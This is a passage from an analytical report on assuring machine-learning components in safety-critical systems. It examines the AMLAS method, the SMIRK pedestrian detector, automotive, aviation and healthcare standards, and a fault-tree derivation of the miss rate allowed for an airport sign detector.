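The percentages are less well justified. The 93% comes from the AMLAS guidance, which uses it only as an example of a performance requirement. Borg and colleagues report that they validated it for SMIRK, first in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests. Such tests can show that a detector reaches 93%, but not that 93% is enough. An earlier paper on monitoring neural networks inspired the limits on false negatives and false positives.

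AMLAS accepts expert reviews and simulations as ways to validate the requirements. For SMIRK, reviewers from the participating organisations, all active in automotive research and development, carried out a formal inspection of the specification. Each reviewer examined it alone before they compared findings at a meeting, and the lead authors then corrected it. The inspection led to two new robustness requirements, on pedestrians' size and appearance. Such an inspection is good at finding omissions and ambiguities but less suited to judging whether 7% is the right limit.

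Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, go further towards deriving performance requirements, using a stop-sign detector as their example. They start with an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps set by comparison with a careful and competent driver. The number of signs a car meets over that distance then determines the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. They also consider how many images the car records of each sign, how the decision software combines them, and how far away the car must recognise the sign to stop comfortably. They conclude that the component must detect a stop sign in 95% of images within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of images, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

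The order of the steps is clear, but Paterson and colleagues don't give the figures needed to derive 95% or 1%. Both numbers also depend heavily on the decision software. If the camera records ten images a second, a 1% error rate means the system falsely detects a stop sign about every ten seconds, so a car that stopped after any single detection would be undriveable.

For the model, Paterson and colleagues combine the three component requirements into a single one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Average precision summarises a detector's recall and precision over all possible confidence thresholds, on a scale from 0 to 1. A predicted box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box enough. A detector that finds 92% of the stop signs and never raises a false alarm has an average precision of about 0.92, so it meets the model requirement but misses the component requirement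 of 95%. Paterson and colleagues do expect developers to show that meeting the chosen minimum satisfies all three component requirements, which 0.90 would not do in this case.

AMLAS requires users to justify in writing how they translate safety requirements into model requirements, and it warns against relying on a single measure. However, it leaves a large part of the work to them because it doesn't prescribe how to calculate a threshold from a tolerable level of risk. Two teams could follow the guidance for the same car and arrive at limits of 7% and 0.7% for missed pedestrians, and only the quality of their justifications would show which limit is adequate.

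### Assurance claim points

With the requirements in place, the safety case has to support the claim that the model satisfies them. Most of the direct evidence comes from the verification tests in stage 5. But a good test result is only convincing if the data were suitable and the developers built the model properly.

AMLAS addresses these doubts with assurance claim points, drawn as small black squares on the diagram. Each marks a step in the argument where the safety case has to justify confidence separately. In the stage 2 pattern, they are on the links between the claim and its context, which is the model and the data. The stage 3 argument justifies confidence in the data, and the stage 4 argument does the same for the model and its development.

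Suppose a detector misses 3% of pedestrians in a test that allows it to miss up to 7%. If the test images came from the same video clips as the training images, that result would be weak evidence of how well it detects pedestrians it wasn't trained on. The main argument would look the same as if the test images had come from separate clips, and the weakness would appear only in the argument about the data.

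Paterson and colleagues note that the stage 1 descriptions of the system and its environment may also need confidence arguments, which they leave out of the diagram to keep it readable. A developer who only fills in the template could therefore overlook these arguments, even though an incomplete description of the environment would weaken the rest of the safety case.

### The data

AMLAS groups data requirements under four headings. Data are relevant if they match the intended use, complete if they cover the conditions in the ODD, balanced if no important group has too few samples, and accurate if the labels and measurements are correct.

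Completeness quickly becomes impractical. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that recognises 43 road signs. With seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, there are 16,856 combinations. They accept that most practical systems won't cover every combination, but developers have to find the missing ones and explain why the gaps don't undermine the safety case.

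Training data can be balanced across the classes that a model distinguishes and still be unbalanced in other ways. The guidance describes a model for detecting acute kidney failure that doctors would use for both men and women, although 93.6% of its training data came from men. Label accuracy also matters. In one study of retinal images, the same model made 30% fewer errors when its labels came from specialists who had settled their disagreements instead of taking a majority vote.

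Borg and colleagues wrote 20 data requirements for SMIRK and generated all the images in the simulator. Eight human figures each walked or ran through 616 scripted scenarios that varied in speed, angle and distance. Five basic shapes, such as cones and cubes, represented objects that should not trigger the brakes. The simulator had each figure's position, so it could label the images automatically.

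The researchers split the data by figure, so that no person appears in more than one set:

| Data set | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

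This split is demanding because the developers trained the detector without any images of children or construction workers. The verification tests therefore measure how well it detects people who look different from those in its training data. The split also leaves only three people in the training data. The full data set includes every type of pedestrian in the simulated ODD, as required, but the development data do not.

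Borg and colleagues checked the balance of the SMIRK data against Swedish statistics on pedestrians killed in collisions with vehicles. Adult men make up half of the data and 57% of the deaths, adult women 37.5% and 31%, and children and young people 12.5% and 12%. The simulator's catalogue contained no girls and no female road workers, which limited what the researchers could do about other imbalances.

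### Training, and the check for unfamiliar objects

In stage 4, developers record why they chose a type of model and how they trained it. They then test the candidate models on the internal test data. Developers often have to trade one kind of error for another. For example, with a lower confidence threshold, a model detects more pedestrians but also raises more false alarms.

Borg and colleagues used the limit of 0.1% false positives per image to set this threshold. A threshold of 0.448 kept the detector within the limit on development data they had held back from training. The detector exceeded the limit on the internal test data, where it produced 444 false positives within 80 metres in 105,588 images, or 0.42%, mostly by mistaking cones and spheres for people.

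Some of SMIRK's false positives are real pedestrians, for whom braking would be the right response. The researchers count a detection as correct only if the area shared by the predicted box and the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover, so a pedestrian detected with too small a box counts as a false positive. They recommend training project teams in these definitions, because newcomers find them hard to grasp.

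SMIRK uses an out-of-distribution check to reject the cones and spheres. This check is a runtime monitor that looks for input unlike the training data. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. Because the network was trained on images from the development data, it should reconstruct similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the reconstruction differs from the original by more than a threshold, SMIRK treats the object as an anomaly and does not brake for it.

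The researchers first fed whole camera images to the autoencoder. This worked for large changes such as nightfall, but a cone takes up so little of the image that it hardly affected the result. They then fed in only the contents of the detected box, stretched to a standard shape. The check was still unreliable at close range, so they turned it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

With the check in place, false positives on the internal test data fell from 444 to 13, well within the limit. Misses within 50 metres rose slightly, from 173 to 193. At this stage, the check seemed to solve the problem.

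When the monitor's result is uncertain, SMIRK leaves the braking to the driver. This protects against ghost braking, but safety in the fallback state then depends on the driver paying attention.

### Independent verification

AMLAS requires developers to keep the verification data away from the people who train the model. Otherwise, the trainers might correct the model's errors on those specific images without improving it in general. The data should focus on difficult but realistic cases. For SMIRK, engineers from a different company did the verification with 208,884 images.

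| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with out-of-distribution check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| False negatives within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest error in position was 12.8 cm, comfortably below 50 cm. Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets all its requirements.

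The component meets the fourth one under the limit in the test report, but not under the limit in the specification. The specification requires 99% of the sequences to be free of repeated misses, which allows 1% to fail, while the test report allows 3%. With the check switched on, 2.3% failed. One of the two limits may be a misprint, but the safety case needs to establish which is right.

The detection and miss percentages also use all images as their denominator, including those with no pedestrian. This makes little difference here because pedestrians appear in 97% of the images. Dividing by the number of pedestrians instead raises the miss rate within 50 metres from 3.2% to 3.4%.

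More serious problems appear when Borg and colleagues break the results down into slices of the data, such as children, running pedestrians and people only partly in view at the edge of the image. Partly visible pedestrians were the hardest to detect. The detector alone found 84% of them, and only 78% with the out-of-distribution check. There were only about 1,000 such images, so they hardly affect the overall result, but a person stepping into view from the side is the sort of pedestrian an emergency brake is useful for.

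The component also had difficulty detecting children, mainly at long range, where they take up only a few pixels. It found over 99% of children within 80 metres and about 76% of those farther away, which is outside the range of the requirements. The researchers call children the most troublesome slice and show that the component still meets the requirements for them.

The published counts suggest a bigger problem with the construction worker. The out-of-distribution check removed 307 false positives within 80 metres, but it also rejected 2,762 correctly detected pedestrians. Of these, 2,546 (92%) were images of the adult male figure, and the construction worker is the only man in the verification data. The detector alone missed him in 54 images, and adding the check raised SMIRK's misses to 2,600.

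All the wrongly rejected pedestrians were within 50 metres of the car. If the three figures appear about equally often at that range, as the scripted scenarios imply, SMIRK missed the construction worker in roughly 9% of the close images. This is above the 7% limit, although the average for all three figures is well below it. The counts don't show why the check rejected him so often, but his work clothes may have looked too different from those of the three people in the training data. These misses matter because real road workers spend much of their time near moving cars.

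The harm this would cause depends on the car's speed. Above about 45 km/h, SMIRK first examines a stationary pedestrian from over 50 metres away, where the check made no such mistakes. At lower speeds, it first examines the pedestrian within the range where the mistakes occurred. SMIRK also follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so a single wrong rejection can stop it from braking for the rest of the encounter.

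The internal tests had not revealed this problem, probably because the two figures in them wore clothes more like those in the training data. The independent verification data exposed it, but a safety case that reports only the average would still miss it. A requirement to meet the 7% limit for each type of pedestrian would have forced the researchers to deal with it.

AMLAS also allows formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a model has a certain property, such as that small changes to an image can't alter its answer. Hawkins and colleagues caution that such a proof may have little practical meaning. Engineers who know that a result is stable as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.06 still don't know how the model behaves in rain. Paterson and colleagues suggest modelling a real condition such as fog instead, and finding the density at which the stop sign detector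 no longer meets its requirement. The engineers can then compare that density with the fog they expect on the road. The SMIRK researchers relied entirely on tests, which they considered much more mature for networks of this kind.

### Back into the car

A model that passes its tests in isolation may still fail as part of a system, for example because the car's computer is too slow. So in stage 6, developers run the complete system through operational scenarios. They also predict what errors the model could make, and must show that the system will detect them and respond acceptably. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that works only in daylight. The car monitors the light level and returns control to the driver when it gets too dark.

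Borg and colleagues identified 2,430 possible combinations of conditions for pedestrians, such as starting point, walking speed and car speed. They reduced these to 25 scenarios that cover every pair of conditions at least once. For example, every pedestrian speed occurs with every car speed, but not with every combination of car speed, distance and direction. They added 13 scenarios that used basic shapes, then repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical values.

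SMIRK never braked for a shape, and it started braking for the pedestrian in all 25 scenarios, but it hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres from the car, which slowed from 11 m/s to about 3 m/s before the collision. In the other, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which hit them at 15.99 m/s. The second result is odd because the car and pedestrian started about a second apart, and a car that brakes hard for a second should slow by several metres per second.

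Both scenarios count as passes because the test only checks whether SMIRK starts to brake. This is consistent with the system safety requirement, which doesn't require SMIRK to prevent every collision. But a reader can't infer from 25 passes that the pedestrian was unharmed each time.

The scenarios also did not reveal the problem with the construction worker. He appeared in four of them, and SMIRK braked each time. Even if the component wrongly rejected him in 9% of encounters, it would pass all four about 69% of the time.

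Borg and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their work. The simulator contains only what they put into it, so the detector has never been tested on the dogs, bushes and litter of a real roadside. All pedestrians have the same radar signature, and all the shapes share another, much simpler one, which may have affected the system tests. SMIRK also works alone, whereas a modern car has several assistance systems that share sensors and brakes. The researchers haven't systematically examined how much of the safety case would carry over to a real vehicle, but they expect the requirements to carry over and the data and deployment stages to change the most.

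The AMLAS template would give only limited help with that step. It includes a claim that the test platform is sufficiently representative of the real one, but the guidance does not develop it. Representativeness is hardly an issue for SMIRK, because its test platform and operating environment are the same simulator, but it could be one of the hardest parts of the argument for a real car.

### Changes since 2021

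The 2025 journal account by Paterson and colleagues keeps the six stages and most of the patterns. One useful addition is a separate claim in stage 5 that the test data are sufficient to verify the intent of each requirement in the operating context. Developers had to justify this in the verification log in the first version, but it is now part of the argument, where a reviewer can challenge it. For SMIRK, a reviewer could ask whether three figures are enough to verify a requirement that covers pedestrians of any appearance.

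AMLAS mainly covers models trained on labelled examples before they go into service. Paterson and colleagues say they are not primarily concerned with generative models such as large language models. Developers who retrain and redeploy a model have to repeat the deployment stage. York has also produced a supplement for healthcare.

The method fits reinforcement learning less well. A reinforcement learning system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, so there may be no fixed set of labelled examples to specify and check in stage 3. The 2021 guidance said only that reinforcement learning might also benefit from the method, especially from the parts on safety requirements and data. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, the 2025 paper that described gaps in the standards for road vehicles, proposes an adapted version called AMLAS-RL.

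## What do other standards and regulators ask for?

AMLAS is voluntary, and a developer who follows it still has to find a performance threshold and someone to judge the result. Regulators and standards bodies fill some of those gaps. They differ in whether they require a safety case, whether they tie performance to a number, and who decides whether the result is good enough.

A regulation is legally binding on the companies it covers, but a standard from a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is voluntary unless a law, an approval authority or a customer's contract requires it.

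### Automated driving: a safety case without a number

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, voted for the first global rules on self-driving vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts with largely the same technical content, and Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the law firm Covington, explains how they differ. The UN Regulation is for places such as the EU and Japan, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation (GTR) is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to adopt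 it.

The UN Regulation was still not in force in December 2026. The treaty procedure takes longer than the month or so after the vote projected in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to the draft, which becomes law at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them do. This fits the January 2027 date that an official of the responsible working party gave in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

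Both texts require a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, calls it the "center of gravity" of the draft GTR. The manufacturer has to argue, with evidence, that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk. It must also run an audited safety management system, show that its simulations are credible, and monitor its vehicles after they go on sale.

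But neither text specifies how often the system may fail. The draft GTR states that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that the system must detect and respond to relevant objects. Sidley notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the negotiations, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in March 2026 that the rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the safety case, the management system and monitoring in service.

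The benchmark for an automated driving system is a competent and careful human driver, and manufacturers have some freedom to decide what that means. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes a British proposal that manufacturers explain how they determine and apply this level of safety. They could compare the system with a model of a reference driver or judge its behaviour directly.

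The choice of reference driver can greatly change how well the learned component has to perform. Suppose the reference driver starts braking 0.75 seconds after a pedestrian comes into view, and the automated car starts braking 0.5 seconds after detecting her. If both brake equally hard, the detector has 0.25 seconds to find her to match the driver, which allows two images at ten images per second. If the reference driver takes 1.5 seconds, the detector has a full second, or ten images. A detector that misses her in half of the images, independently each time, would be too late in 25% of encounters if the benchmark is the faster driver, but in only 0.1% if it is the slower one. Real misses cluster, so the second figure is optimistic, but an assessor would still need to know which driver the manufacturer assumed.

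The approval authority reviews the safety case under the UN Regulation, but a designated assessor may do so under the GTR, depending on the country. These arrangements fit the United States poorly because manufacturers there certify their own vehicles and federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety agency, lists a "valid Safety Case" among the draft's requirements, but the vote did not change American law, and Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations. The agency is updating its voluntary guidance instead. According to summaries of working papers by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the update may include a chapter on safety cases, and the public can comment until July 2027.

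Those papers also show that authorities have yet to settle how to do the assessment. In September 2026, Britain identified some requirements in the UN Regulation that have no specific assessment provisions, and some assessment provisions that have no corresponding requirement. Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which a single model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding how to drive. Investigators may be unable to reproduce such a model's errors or find their cause. Developers also can't easily apply AMLAS-style requirements for a pedestrian detector to a system that has no separate one.

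Another British paper considers approving a driving system as a separate unit that its supplier could sell to several manufacturers. This would avoid repeating the same audit for every vehicle. However, the supplier might withhold information the vehicle manufacturer needs, and it could be unclear who is legally responsible.

The EU already has binding rules that require documentation showing that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users in the relevant scenarios throughout its lifetime. The rules don't use the term "safety case". They include an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, though driving regulation rarely includes such a number. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but it sets no accident rate.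 Ministers decide whether to authorise a vehicle, and the government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

### Standards that make developers set their own targets

ISO 21448 (2022) gives engineers more detailed guidance on the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. It covers a working detector that misses a pedestrian because of her dark coat, whereas a loose camera cable is a fault and falls under ISO 26262.

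The standard distinguishes between an acceptance criterion, for example one dangerous false braking per million kilometres, and a validation target, which specifies the evidence needed to show that the system meets it. If false brakings occur at random and the test drives represent normal use, about three million kilometres without one would support that criterion with 95% confidence. Developers set both numbers and have to justify them.

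Developers also sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Tests can show that the risk in known hazardous scenarios is low enough. For unknown ones, developers have to search for new scenarios and argue that few hazardous ones remain undiscovered. Finally, they evaluate the evidence and recommend for or against release.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, makes the safety case its central requirement. It lists topics the case must address, including machine learning, maintenance and the behaviour of other road users, and it calls for an independent assessment. It sets no minimum performance and prescribes no road test. For example, an assessor can reject a safety case that ignores cyclists, but the standard sets no maximum miss rate for detecting them.

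### ISO/PAS 8800 and the stop-sign detector

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It requires a safety argument for the AI system but leaves the performance thresholds to the developer.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies only part of the specification to the stop-sign detector that Paterson and colleagues also used. BSI, the British standards body, published the example. Hawkins co-created AMLAS and largely follows its stages here, so the example is not an independent test of either method.

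Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers have to trace each requirement for the AI system to its origin, which can be a vehicle safety requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a known cause of errors. They also have to tell the vehicle's engineers if the AI system falls short of its requirements or meets them for only some inputs. For example, if a stop-sign detector works well except in thick fog, the engineers could keep the car from driving itself in thick fog or add a map of stop signs.

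Each test of an AI component must have pass/fail criteria, and these are easy to get wrong. Under one of the example's requirements, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame" where there is no stop sign. A tester who took this literally would accept false detections in 99 out of 100 images. Hawkins presumably meant fewer than 1% of images, as in the version by Paterson and colleagues.

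As in AMLAS, complete data are hard to obtain. Hawkins lists six features of the environment, three (such as fog) with four levels each and three (such as damage to the sign) with three levels each. The developers have to obtain samples of all 1,728 combinations that can occur. One image of each of the 43 classes of German traffic signs in each combination would take 74,304 images, but the example uses about 52,000. Hawkins fills gaps with synthetic images, using mathematical models to add fog and generative AI to add glare and rain, and people check random samples. The safety case would then need evidence that a detector that works in artificial rain also works in real rain.

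The vehicle is for British roads, so the developers remove images of German signs that do not apply there, but this can't supply British signs that are missing from the German collection. Another requirement is that the data contain equal numbers of every sign in the British traffic regulations. The developers balance the data partly by combining rare warning signs for different animals into one class, which makes the numbers more even but doesn't meet the requirement as written.

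The detector must keep a mean average precision of at least 0.90 in every listed condition, including heavy fog, and the verifiers want to show that it sees stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The fog test doesn't establish either claim. The detector reached 0.90 with simulated haze up to a strength of 0.5, but Hawkins doesn't translate that strength into metres of visibility or report how human drivers perform. If verification reveals a weakness, he suggests renegotiating the requirement so that the system only operates up to a certain level of fog.

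### Why aircraft software has a level instead of a failure rate

Aviation authorities set some of the strictest numerical safety targets in any industry. For large airliners, the usual target for a catastrophic failure condition is less than one occurrence per billion flight hours. Engineers can calculate such figures for hardware because parts such as pumps and sensors wear out at measurable rates. If two pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in a given hour is one in ten billion.

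This calculation doesn't work for software. A programming error is in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it, so two identical computers given the same input will fail together. Testing can't establish such a low failure rate either, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years.

Aircraft engineers assign software a development assurance level according to how severe the effects of an error could be, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Under DO-178C, developers must meet 71 objectives at level A but only 26 at level D. The level doesn't predict how often the software will fail, and engineers normally leave software errors out of the probability calculation for the system.

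A neural network doesn't fit this division. Suppose a network misses the sign in 2% of the images that contain one. Its developers may have followed every step perfectly and still expect these misses, which they can't correct the way they would correct a line of code. An assurance level doesn't establish whether 2% is acceptable. The developers also can't treat 2% like the failure rate of a pump, because a dirty sign may cause a series of misses and a second copy of the network would miss the same images. They need both a rigorous development process and a separate argument about the errors that remain.

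The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It introduces "learning assurance", which extends the traditional checks to data and training. Applicants also have to define performance metrics and assess how well the model will generalise beyond its test data. The paper is non-binding guidance. In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which would give parts of this approach a more formal status.

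The industry's counterpart is ARP6983/ED-324, a joint process standard from two committees, SAE's G-34 in the United States and EUROCAE's WG-114 in Europe. The committees started from the gaps that SAE International described in its 2021 report. Following such a standard counts toward a manufacturer's certification only if the aviation authority accepts the standard as a means of compliance.

Aircraft manufacturers submit safety assessments and proof of compliance with individual rules, but they don't have to combine these into a single safety case document. The requirement for air traffic services is closer to a safety case. Under EU Regulation 2017/373, a provider that changes its system must give a complete, documented and valid argument that the change meets its safety criteria. A learned component in a control tower could therefore need an explicit safety argument even if a similar one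 in a cockpit would not.

### Healthcare: a duty on the maker and the hospital

In England, manufacturers of health software must follow the clinical safety standard DCB0129, and organisations that introduce the software must follow DCB0160. The NHS's *Guidance on Clinical Safety requirements* bases this obligation on the Health and Social Care Act 2012. Both groups must produce a clinical safety case. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, a hospital can ask the manufacturer for its safety documentation and should receive it. The edition of DCB0129 that NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018) lists as active is older than AMLAS.

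The hospital needs its own safety case because the risk depends on how closely its clinicians check the software's output. If the hospital uses the software to decide which scans radiologists read, they may never see a scan on which the software missed a tumour.

Who judges a product's safety depends on its route to market. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* describes how its Clinical Safety Group issues an authority to release software after the supplier has completed the required assessments. The group does not check whether the product complies with medical device law, which is a separate obligation. Under NHS guidance for developers, a medical device implemented in a health IT system must also comply with DCB0129.

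NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, last edited in February 2023, is a separate, voluntary supplement to AMLAS. It asks manufacturers to involve clinicians in tasks that engineers might otherwise do alone, such as setting requirements and checking data. It also asks them to justify their performance measures in terms of patient safety, including how they balance sensitivity (the medical term for recall) against specificity (the share of healthy people the software correctly clears). The supplement gives no minimum for either and says there is no single best balance.

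It does warn that high performance is not the same as safe performance, especially for rare conditions. For example, software might be tested on scans from 1,000 people with cancer, 20 of whom have a rare type. If it finds 931 of the 980 common cancers and 5 of the 20 rare ones, its overall sensitivity is 93.6%. It would meet a requirement of 93% while missing three out of four rare cancers. NHS Digital therefore expects manufacturers to need a collection of measures.

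Some requirements have no obvious numerical measure. The supplement calls properties such as trust "soft constraints" and lets manufacturers add them to the AMLAS argument alongside performance and robustness. For example, a hospital may need clinicians to understand why the software flagged a scan so that they can tell when to overrule it. The criteria for soft constraints may be largely qualitative, so the manufacturer, clinicians and safety engineers have to agree on them early, before anyone claims that the software meets them.

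### Guidance for any industry

*Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC-153B; SCSC, 2022) lists objectives for autonomous systems in any industry. The objectives apply at three levels: the computation (such as a network that classifies images), the architecture around it, and the complete platform. One platform objective is to define acceptably safe behaviour. One architecture objective is that the system tolerates inputs inconsistent with those used in training.

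Users have to provide evidence that they meet the objectives, or argue why an objective needs only superficial treatment in their case. They can organise the safety argument as they like. Words such as "appropriate" and "suitable" keep the guidance widely applicable, but users have to define and defend them for their own system. The guidance says that its objectives have a stronger basis in theory than in practice, and that even after several projects they are not yet "proven through use".

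A technical report from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), sorts AI technologies into three groups: those for which existing functional safety standards are enough, those for which developers can close the gap with additional measures, and those for which no known measures would suffice. Technical reports contain no binding requirements, but ISO and IEC planned to provide them in a follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

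None of the documents below sets a minimum recall or maximum miss rate for learned components in general. The EU driving rules and aircraft certification give numbers for the whole system or for a failure condition, and engineers have to work out what those numbers mean for a model. The others set no numerical safety threshold, although several require developers to choose one.

| Document | Legal status | Safety case? | Quantitative target? | Who judges? |
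|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation on automated driving | Adopted by vote; objection period runs to end of January 2027 | Yes | No fixed number; at least as safe as a competent and careful driver | Approval authority |
| Global Technical Regulation | Template for national rules | Yes | No fixed number | Depends on the country |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding | Equivalent documentation | Indicative 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour; alternatives allowed | Approval authority |
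| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Law; full scheme planned for 2027 | Not named in the central safety test | No fixed number; careful and competent drivers as benchmark | Ministers |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard | Documented case for release | Developer sets criteria and validation targets | Developer, or whoever requires the standard |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | Yes, for the AI system | Developer derives it | Developer, or whoever requires the specification |
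| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard | Yes | Developer sets it | Independent assessor |
| EASA concept paper | Guidance; rulemaking began in 2025 | Safety assessment | Applicant sets model metrics; system targets come from certification rules | EASA |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Industry standard; needs an authority's acceptance to count in certification | Evidence for certification | System targets come from certification rules | Aviation authority |
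| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Mandatory in England | Yes, from maker and user | No | Maker and health organisation; NHS England for some products |
| NHS supplement to AMLAS | Voluntary guidance | Yes, through AMLAS | Maker justifies its own measures | Not specified |
| SCSC-153B | Voluntary guidance | Evidence for each objective, in any structure | No | Not specified |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Informative report | No | No | Nobody; it contains no requirements |

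## How does a safety target become a performance requirement?

Aviation rules limit how often a warning function may fail, but the people who train a neural network need to know how many images it may get wrong. Pai works through the steps from the first number to the second for the aircraft braking system that detects No Entry signs.

### From the aircraft to the component

The hazard analysis starts with what could happen to the aircraft. It could taxi into a prohibited area, such as a one-way taxiway, or turn onto a road that crosses the taxiway. The alert only backs up the pilots, so the analysts rate its failure as "minor". In aviation, this means a slight loss of safety margin or a little more work for the crew. The corresponding limit is one failure per thousand flight hours (10⁻³ per hour). The system can also brake by itself, but Pai leaves that function out. If the crew relied on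 automatic braking, the consequences of a missed sign would probably be worse and the limit stricter.

A fault tree connects this limit to the component. It is a diagram with an unwanted event at the top and the possible causes branching out below. Where any one of several rare causes is enough to produce an event, the probability of the event is roughly the sum of theirs. The event at the top of Pai's tree is a malfunction of the alert, which either stays silent at a No Entry sign or sounds when there isn't one. Its possible causes are:

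- a fault in the cockpit warning system that displays the alert
- a fault in the braking controller that triggers it
- a wrong answer from the ML component to the controller
- random hardware failures elsewhere.

The tree leaves out errors in conventional software, as is usual in aviation, but Pai assigns the ML component a failure probability based on the network's failure rate over the images it receives.

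The component's share of the limit comes from an earlier study of the system. In *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (2024), Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues limited missed signs to 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Over a four-hour flight, that is 10⁻⁴ per hour, a tenth of the total limit. An aircraft passes two No Entry signs per flight on average, so they halved the per-flight figure to get 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, or one miss in 5,000 signs.

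Pai describes the halved figure as a limit per flight and also per taxi operation, but the halving makes sense only if it applies to each sign. At a large airport, an aircraft that passed ten signs and had a 2 × 10⁻⁴ probability of missing each one would exceed the budget for the flight by a factor of five.

Pai keeps these numbers but corrects the tree. The earlier version treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function, as if equipment had failed. An alert can also be missing when all the equipment works, because the network did not recognise the sign.

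### Six images out of twelve

The component decides on the basis of 12 images because there is no time for more. The system has to detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 metres while it brakes. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, which is enough for 12 images at ten per second.

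The component confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of the 12 images, in any order. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If p is the probability of a miss in one image, and the misses are independent of each other, the probability of failure is:

P(failure) = Σ C(12,i) · pⁱ · (1−p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 7 to 12

C(12,i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are misses. There are 792 ways to choose seven, so for p = 0.1 the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The other five terms bring the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵.

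| Images missed (p) | Signs missed | Compared with the limit of 1 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 2 million | 400 times better |
| 10% | 1 in 20,000 | 4 times better |
| 12.4% | 1 in 5,000 | Just meets it |
| 20% | 1 in 256 | 20 times worse |

The highest acceptable miss rate is therefore 12.4%. Pai chooses 10% to leave a margin, so the network's requirement is a recall of at least 0.9 per image on the test data.

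The permitted miss rate depends on the confirmation rule as well as the target. The network could miss about 17% of images if the rule required five hits, but only about 8% if it required seven. Requiring fewer hits allows more misses, but it also means that fewer false detections are enough to trigger an alert. Pai reports that Dmitriev and colleagues required five hits and used a rougher formula, which gave a permitted miss rate of 19%. Under the formula above, a network with that miss rate and a five-hit rule would miss one sign in 2,500, twice as many as the limit allows.

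Pai also derives a "tolerable miss ratio" of 0.187 for each set of 12 images, which allows two misses. This requirement is hard to interpret because it could apply to each approach or to the average over all approaches. If it applies to each approach, a network that misses 10% of images at random would fail it, with three or more misses in 11% of approaches, even though the network would confirm almost every sign and meet the safety target. If it applies to the average, it would be redundant because the 10% limit is stricter.

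### When one cause spoils all twelve images

In the table, halving the per-image miss rate from 10% to 5% makes missed signs a hundred times rarer. Voting over several images has this large an effect only if the misses are independent, which is unlikely because the 12 images show the same sign within 1.2 seconds, in the same light and through the same lens. Mud covering half the sign, for example, would appear in all of them.

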